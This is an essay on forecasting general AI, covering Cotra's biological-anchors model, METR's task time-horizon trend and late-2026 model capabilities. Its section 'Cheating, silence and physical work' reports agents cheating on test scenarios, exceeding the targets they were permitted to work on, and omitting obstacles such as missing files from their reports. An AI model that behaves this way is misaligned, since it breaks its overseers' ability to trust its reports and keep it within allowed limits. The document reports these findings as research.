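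Electrical stimulation has a more mixed record. The most common method passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) combined studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on cognition, though other researchers objected to how they grouped the results. Alternating current, which experimenters tune to the brain's own rhythms, has produced better results. Grover and colleagues (2022) applied it to people aged 65 to 88 for twenty minutes on four consecutive days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later. A 2023 meta-analysis of about a hundred studies of alternating current found modest to moderate improvements. These results are encouraging for people whose memory is failing, but remembering more words from a list doesn't show that someone would do better research.

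### With the assistant, and without it

AI assistants already change what adults can do much more than any drug does. They count as augmentation by Vinge's standard, which included ordinary tools. Under a stricter standard, they would count only if people remained more capable after they stopped using them.

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks from their own fields and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The experiment measured the combined performance of the person and the software, which is what an employer mostly cares about.

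Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students both with and without the tool:

| Version of AI during maths practice | Practice score | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints instead of answers | 127% higher | About the same |

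The comparisons are with students who had no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved students' performance while they used it but left them worse at mathematics, probably because many of them asked for the answer. The tutor did not cause this harm, but its much larger boost also disappeared when students had to work alone. These students used GPT-4, which is now old. A stronger model would do better on the practice questions, but students could be even more tempted to let it do the work.

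Wider evidence from education is also mixed. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently.

Professionals who use AI can also lose or gain skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. By contrast, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that AI suggestions raised the number of problems customer-service agents solved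 per hour by about 15%. When the software failed, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it.

The difference may depend on what the software leaves for people to do. A support agent reads each suggestion and decides whether to send it, and so may learn how good agents handle a complaint. A doctor who waits for the software to draw a box around a growth gets less practice at looking. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, professionals studied with similar programs, and the quality of their unaided moves improved noticeably. This is augmentation even by the stricter standard, though only within one game.

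The claim that smarter people would speed up progress depends most on scientists. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, more than a sixth of a forty-hour week. But 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while 25% had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A scientist who has ideas twice as fast will not make discoveries twice as fast if each experiment still takes a month.

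AI assistance is also the only kind of augmentation that benefits directly from the growth in computing. Each new model improves the tool without requiring an operation, a prescription or a new generation of children. But the same growth brings the software closer to doing the job without a human.

### What chess teams suggest

Chess players soon tried the human–computer teams that Vinge had proposed. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Software helped both players catch tactical mistakes, which largely removed Kasparov's advantage.

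Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at choosing which positions to examine and at comparing the programs' advice. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, or a stronger player with a machine and a worse method.

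That advantage did not last. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours from the rules alone, then played a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, winning 28 and losing none. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly all top games are now drawn. A skilled human may occasionally choose a better line than the engine, but this rarely changes the result. People could therefore improve on the machines' play for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion, but added very little after about twenty.

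Adding a person to an AI can even make the result worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that combinations performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, but to hurt when the AI was better, because people could not reliably tell when to overrule it. Combinations did better at creating things such as text and images than at making decisions.

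Research is much broader than chess, and people can still choose the questions, run experiments and decide which results matter, so the partnership could last longer than it did in chess, at least for some of the work. It could also end sooner, because chess programs improved more slowly from 1997 to 2017 than general models do today.

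## 2020 to 2026: estimating the computing needed to train general intelligence

The brain estimates of the 1990s left out the computing needed for training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based a forecast for Open Philanthropy on this requirement. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as a trained model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AGI that people were slow to use might not meet this standard.

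Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford to train one, as methods improved, computing became cheaper and budgets grew.

### How much computing would training take?

For a neural network, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points**

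Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16. A "second of experience" is the amount of material a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text, however quickly the model processes it.

Larger networks need more training data. Cotra expected a network of this kind to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The trend among existing networks suggested that a network of this size would need 1,700 × parameters^0.8 data points, or about 6.5 × 10^14.

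Cotra was most uncertain about the length of each data point. She calls this the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for a model that runs a company.

Long horizons may be necessary if the crucial ability is learning new skills over months, as people do. But trainers may find shortcuts, such as rewarding actions that usually lead to good results later, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth. They can also teach a model short steps of reasoning and let it chain them together, which is close to what developers later did. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play twenty-minute matches well with a horizon of about two minutes.

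Cotra therefore used three versions of the neural-network estimate and added three other "anchors", or biological comparisons. Each weight is the probability she gave to that anchor being roughly right:

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn somewhat less efficiently than a child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each data point lasts 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
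| Genome | The model has as many parameters as human DNA has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Each data point lasts 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each data point lasts 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as evolution did | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with a person's first 32 years, or about a billion seconds, in which a brain performs some 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because artificial networks need far more examples than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, on ten thousand lifetimes of play. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because it implied that companies could probably have trained a transformative model already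 for $1 billion or less, and none had. For the same reason she ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those below 10^27, which raised the anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28.

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Most animals have been tiny, so she assumed 10^21 worms alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP. AlphaStar learned a complicated game with less computing than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the amount of computing in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

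The genome anchor relies on the idea that evolution searched for a short set of instructions for building a brain, which Kurzweil had also used against Allen. Cotra found evidence against the anchor in mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the length of the instructions determined the cost of training, two or three million dollars should already have been enough to train a small model that could quickly learn new video games, but nobody had such a model in 2020.

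### From FLOP to a date

Cotra assumed three trends, which Epoch AI and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, summarise:

- Better methods halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly, and never exceeds 1% of the largest economy's output.

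The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, so it makes a good example. Suppose that its requirement halves every two years:

1. **Find the requirement in 2025.** Five years of better methods reduce 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 5 × 10^33.
2. **Find what a developer can afford.** In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
3. **Count the doublings between them.** The requirement is about 13 million times too large, which is 23.7 doublings.
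4. **Add the growth rates.** Each year, methods contribute 0.5 doublings, cheaper computing 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, for a total of 1.4.
5. **Divide.** At 1.4 doublings a year, 23.7 doublings take 17 years, which gives a date of 2042.

By then the training run would cost about $360 billion. If spending stayed at $1 billion, the same gap would not close until 2051.

Cotra gave each anchor a wide range of possible requirements around its median. For any year, her model estimates the largest affordable training run, then adds up, across the anchors, the weighted probability that the true requirement is no larger. This gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. It cannot exceed 90%, because she assumed that if all the anchors were too low, nobody would build transformative AI this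 century.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that this kind of forecast had never worked and never would. His essay begins with an imagined debate in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, when a supercomputer should match the brain's computing power. An imagined Yudkowsky, with no knowledge of later events, replies that a machine need not use computing as a brain does, so the amount a brain uses cannot show when AI will arrive. He compares Moravec's method to forecasting AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

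On this view, the computing required depends mostly on how well people understand intelligence. It might range from a tiny fraction of the computing evolution used, with good methods, to more than that total with poor ones. Forecasters cannot use biology to predict how quickly people will move from poor methods to good ones. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s if the present one took that long to pay off.

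He suspected that such estimates would always give a date about thirty years away. Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), paraphrases him as predicting that someone will publish another thirty-year estimate two years before the end of the world. Cotra's answer was that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050, which would mean that the wait was shrinking as it should.

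In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method. He argued that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a rough upper bound, and a cleverer approach would only bring AI sooner. This answers the point about watts well, but it loses much of the precision that a median of 2050 seems to offer, and it works only if brute force would eventually succeed.

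In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano said he thought it had misread Moravec, whose 1988 book predicted when hardware would match the brain's power: before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 for a $1,000 computer. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. That date has not yet passed, and it looks like a much better forecast than 2010.

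Shulman made the strongest case that hardware explained more of AI's progress than growth in the number of researchers did, since computing had grown by many powers of ten over the field's history and the number of researchers by only a few. He also thought Moravec's comparisons had held up fairly well, because AI advanced rapidly once researchers could afford roughly the amounts of computing Moravec had identified, though this happened some years later than Moravec forecast.

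Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked whether a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA could match GPT-3 with any amount of computing, which it plainly could not. Mark Xu suggested in reply that each method benefits from extra computing only up to a limit, and that new methods matter largely because they raise that limit.

Christiano described an experiment with chess programs that supports both sides. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But no practical amount of hardware could bring the 1995 software up to the 2015 standard, which makes software seem more important. Which mattered more depends on whether one measures progress against an old standard or a new one, and the same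 choice later mattered a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

### One model, three dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Hadshar lists several corrections to the price of computing: new chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers used more of their chips' capacity. Cotra's estimate for 2025 rose to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, more than nine times the figure in the worked example. At 1.4 doublings a year, that increase accounts for only a little over two years of the ten-year change. Most of the change must have had other causes, and Cotra attributed it largely to further thought and discussion.

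That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters predicted several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left the anchors alone:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
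| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

(Hadshar uses 2.5 years as Cotra's doubling time for spending from 2025 onwards. The worked example above uses two years, which Cotra's reasoning gave for 2025 to 2040.)

The superforecasters' lower forecast for spending growth delayed the projected date the most, but by 2023 their figure for the largest training run at the end of 2024 was already too low. Their forecast of progress in methods was better than Cotra's, although it covered only image recognition and a much shorter period.

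The superforecasters did not believe the 2090 date either. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, so they evidently thought machines might be able to replace human workers without causing such growth.

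### The input that went wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The review uses John Crox's comparison of real trends with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023. They had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical computing grew 3.6-fold and methods became three times as efficient each year.

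The 2020 estimates were close on spending and the price of computing. Leaving out the growing length of training runs was a smaller mistake. The large error was in training methods, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because a transformative model would have to do many things that no single benchmark measures. Her concern was reasonable, and the slower rate accounts for only part of the error. With the 16-month rate, the worked example gives 2038 instead of 2042.

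The larger problem was that the target stayed fixed at AlexNet's performance. That was an easy standard by 2019, and methods had improved much more on frontier tasks. Christiano's chess example shows the same pattern, and so does Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the difficulty of the target.

Two critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, but mentioned in passing that little research supported its estimate of how fast methods would improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected methods to improve faster than Cotra did. He also objected that she had used fixed values for important growth rates. The model therefore allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much computing was needed, but almost none about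 how fast developers would approach that amount. This helps explain why it gave such a low probability to dates before 2030.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. No new approach had made the calculation irrelevant by early 2026, and performance had kept improving fairly predictably with scale. Reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, seemed to Alexander too small a change to count as a new approach. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, because either the existing approach would succeed quickly or researchers would look for another.

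### The date with corrected inputs

Cotra's 2020 assumptions implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run by July of that year, used about 5 × 10^26. The close match was partly luck, since by 2022 Cotra thought her price estimate had been too pessimistic and a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely than she had assumed.

The medium-horizon calculation can therefore restart from Grok 4. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020, the requirement had fallen from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^32 by mid-2025, or 250,000 times what Grok 4 used. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year and methods keep improving threefold, developers would close that gap in a little over five years, in late 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he reran Davidson's version of the model.

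The table shows what happens with other rates for methods. The last column assumes that budgets stop growing in mid-2030, after which only better chips add computing, at 49% a year:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Date if computing keeps growing 3.6-fold | Date if budgets stop growing in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, about what Cotra assumed | 2036 | 2043 |
| 1.5 times | 2034 | 2039 |
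| 3 times | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10 times | 2027 | 2027 |

With her original rate of improvement in methods and a limit on budgets, the corrected date is 2043, a year from the first calculation. Changing the rate to threefold a year moves the date thirteen years earlier, to 2030. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, tenfold a year, would move it to 2027. Forecasters cannot justify a date to within a few years unless they can measure this rate more precisely.

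The corrected date of 2030 also depends on methods improving about 70,000-fold in total from 2020. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra limited the total gain for each anchor. A firm limit would delay the date no matter how fast early progress was. The date's agreement with many forecasters' current views adds little support, because those forecasters are looking at the same recent progress.

If the true requirement is ten times higher, reaching it takes 2.4 years longer under Cotra's original trends and about one year longer under the corrected ones. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the model's estimates. But reaching 3 × 10^34 FLOP sooner would not be evidence that this estimate of the requirement is correct.

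The anchors can be checked one at a time. Assuming methods improve threefold a year and budgets level off in mid-2030, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in 2024 and should reach the short-horizon anchor in 2027, the genome anchor in 2029, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030, the long-horizon anchor in 2036 and the evolution anchor in 2040. The year 2024 passed without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lifetime anchor. If 2030 does too, reaching the last two anchors on these dates will require methods to keep improving threefold a year for another six to ten years while budgets stay flat.

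## 2025 to 2026: measuring how long a task AI can complete

Changing one input to Cotra's model, the yearly gain from better training methods, moved its forecast date by thirteen years. By 2025, AI models were doing enough useful work for researchers to measure their performance directly, so forecasters could extend that trend instead. Measured performance already includes the effects of more chips, better methods and better data, so forecasters don't have to estimate each one separately. They still need a threshold, but it can be a level of ability instead of an amount of computation.

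Most test scores are poor measures of AI progress. A score that runs from 0 to 100% becomes useless near the top, and a rise from 60% to 70% has no obvious meaning outside the test. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's graph of time horizons became one of the most widely shared charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the graph had introduced many people to the idea that AI would matter a great deal.

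### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Collect tasks.** Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
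3. **Run the model.** The model gets software tools and attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. **Read off the horizon.** This is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, it is the S-shaped curve that statisticians call logistic. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A technical note by METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the horizon at any success rate p:

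**horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 13% chance of completing tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

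The measure is based on how long a task takes a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks at the horizon, so an AI does not have a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

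### From an hour to more than a day

METR's first graph showed the horizon doubling about every 196 days from 2019 to early 2025, when the best model reached roughly an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the measurements with more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. The last row of this table comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR:

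| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

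The measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's, although neither model had changed. The switch alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

By then the test was becoming too easy for the models. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and she decided her forecast had been much too cautious. But she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test, leaving few tasks that could reveal its limit. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

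It then built harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The 27 hours are also close to Cotra's original forecast, which may have been better than she thought, though the harder tasks make the comparison loose.

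### Extending the line to a month and a year

The formula that earlier forecasters used for computing, doubling time × log₂(required ÷ available), also works for time horizons. From a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, it takes 2.6 doublings to reach a month of work (167 hours) and 6.2 to reach a year (2,000 hours). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.5 doublings if the ratio between the two horizons stays the same as it was for GPT-5. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

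| Doubling time | A month of work, 50% success | A year of work, 50% success | A year of work, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (since 2024, version 1.1) | July 2027 | May 2028 | December 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | September 2027 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, version 1.1) | October 2027 | February 2029 | December 2029 |
| 6.4 months (2019 to 2025) | April 2028 | March 2030 | July 2031 |
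| 12 months (an invented slowdown) | July 2029 | February 2033 | July 2035 |

Every date in the table falls well within fifteen years. The horizon would stay below a year of work until late 2041 only if each doubling took more than 29 months, eight times as long as now. Even requiring 99% success, if GPT-5's curve holds that far out, would delay the year-long horizon only to 2031 at the present rate.

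METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the doubling time may not stay constant. Growth in training compute will probably slow by the early 2030s, which would lengthen it. AI could shorten it by speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate.

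The larger doubt is what time horizon would amount to general intelligence. Nobody has shown that a year is enough or that a month is too short. METR counts only coherent tasks that people cannot easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. But many year-long projects can be split into parts, at least once somebody has planned them, so an AI with a one-month horizon might finish some of them. Even an AI with a one-year horizon for software might be unable to run a school.

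### How solid are the hours?

The human times are a weak part of the measurement. In version 1.1, 31 of the 228 tasks were supposed to take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the present rate, that would shift the dates in the table by only about four months.

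One bias could affect the trend itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it really does. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Difficulty barely rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in those two years reflected little new ability. This does not apply to the growth since.

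Because people also fail at long tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that AI should be compared with people's own success rates instead of a fixed 50%, and that this comparison gives better evidence that growth in time horizons is faster than exponential. METR gives its data on human failures little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Both points are reasonable, since an AI that succeeds on half of all 30-hour tasks may already beat many professionals, but the results of poorly motivated contractors are not a good measure of what people can do.

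Measuring much longer horizons this way may be impossible. Timing two people on each of fifty year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours of skilled work. It would also take a year, and at the present rate the horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR does not think that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do every eight-hour job. The people it timed were like new hires, who have to learn how a project works before changing it, so an employee who already knows the project would finish sooner. METR also expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten between kinds of work, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

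Easy scoring matters for training as well as measurement, because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it might not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

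METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

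Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The 46% overall rate suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If ability at real work is growing as fast as METR's measure, a tenfold gap delays the dates in the table by about a year.

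Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task AI can complete is growing far more slowly than METR's trend implies. Naam compared the companies' figures at 80% success with an extrapolation of that trend, which gave 26.7 hours for September 2026. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

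The extrapolation was too high, because METR's later figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% figures is the same as GPT-5's, this would be about five hours at 80%. A 25-fold gap remains, which is serious for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, since it covers only June to October, and some tasks in real work may be impossible as written.

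*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Two of the models Hong tested lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising about 14 points a year. The index is good evidence that models are improving across many tests, but Hong's result shows that a model can have the best score and still not be a satisfactory employee.

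The strongest evidence of high ability comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures in analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem in 2012 as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

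These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They do not show that it is equally capable in other fields, because mathematics has unusually reliable checks. A day after the models found the local smoothing proof, it had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. That success rate is far higher than METR's curve implies for day-long software tasks, which supports METR's view that horizons differ widely between fields. But the calculations were well defined, and physicists also have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

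Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing that kind of choice in *TasteVal* (October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. This is a counterexample to the claim that models lack research judgement. However, the model was working toward a measurable goal that someone else had set, whereas the AI-designed tests that METR's staff rejected had no score to improve. METR (2026) made a similar distinction for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, finding a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but concluding that the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

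### Cheating, silence and physical work

A model that passes a test by cheating looks more capable than it is, and some models still cheat often. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The differences suggest developers can reduce the problem considerably. OpenAI also reports rapid progress on a related test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

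Agents can also fail to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in the company's coding software substantially reduced the omissions. Such omissions do more harm as tasks get longer. A person can quickly recheck an hour of work, but an agent that doesn't mention a missing file on the first day of a month-long project could waste the remaining twenty workdays.

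None of these measurements covers physical work. METR's tasks and the tests of mathematics, physics and research all happen on a computer, so a forecaster cannot use them to predict when a robot will be able to nurse a patient.

### Which definitions of AGI do current models meet?

The answer depends on the standard. *Position*, the 2023 paper on levels of AGI, counted the original ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of mental tasks. Today's models easily meet that standard. The higher ones are harder:

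| Standard | Do models meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| *Position*'s "competent AGI": as good as a typical skilled adult at most mental tasks | In programming and mathematics, but nobody has shown it for most tasks |
| Legg's "minimal AGI": the mental tasks most people typically perform | Close, but probably not reliably enough |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than 90% of professionals at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
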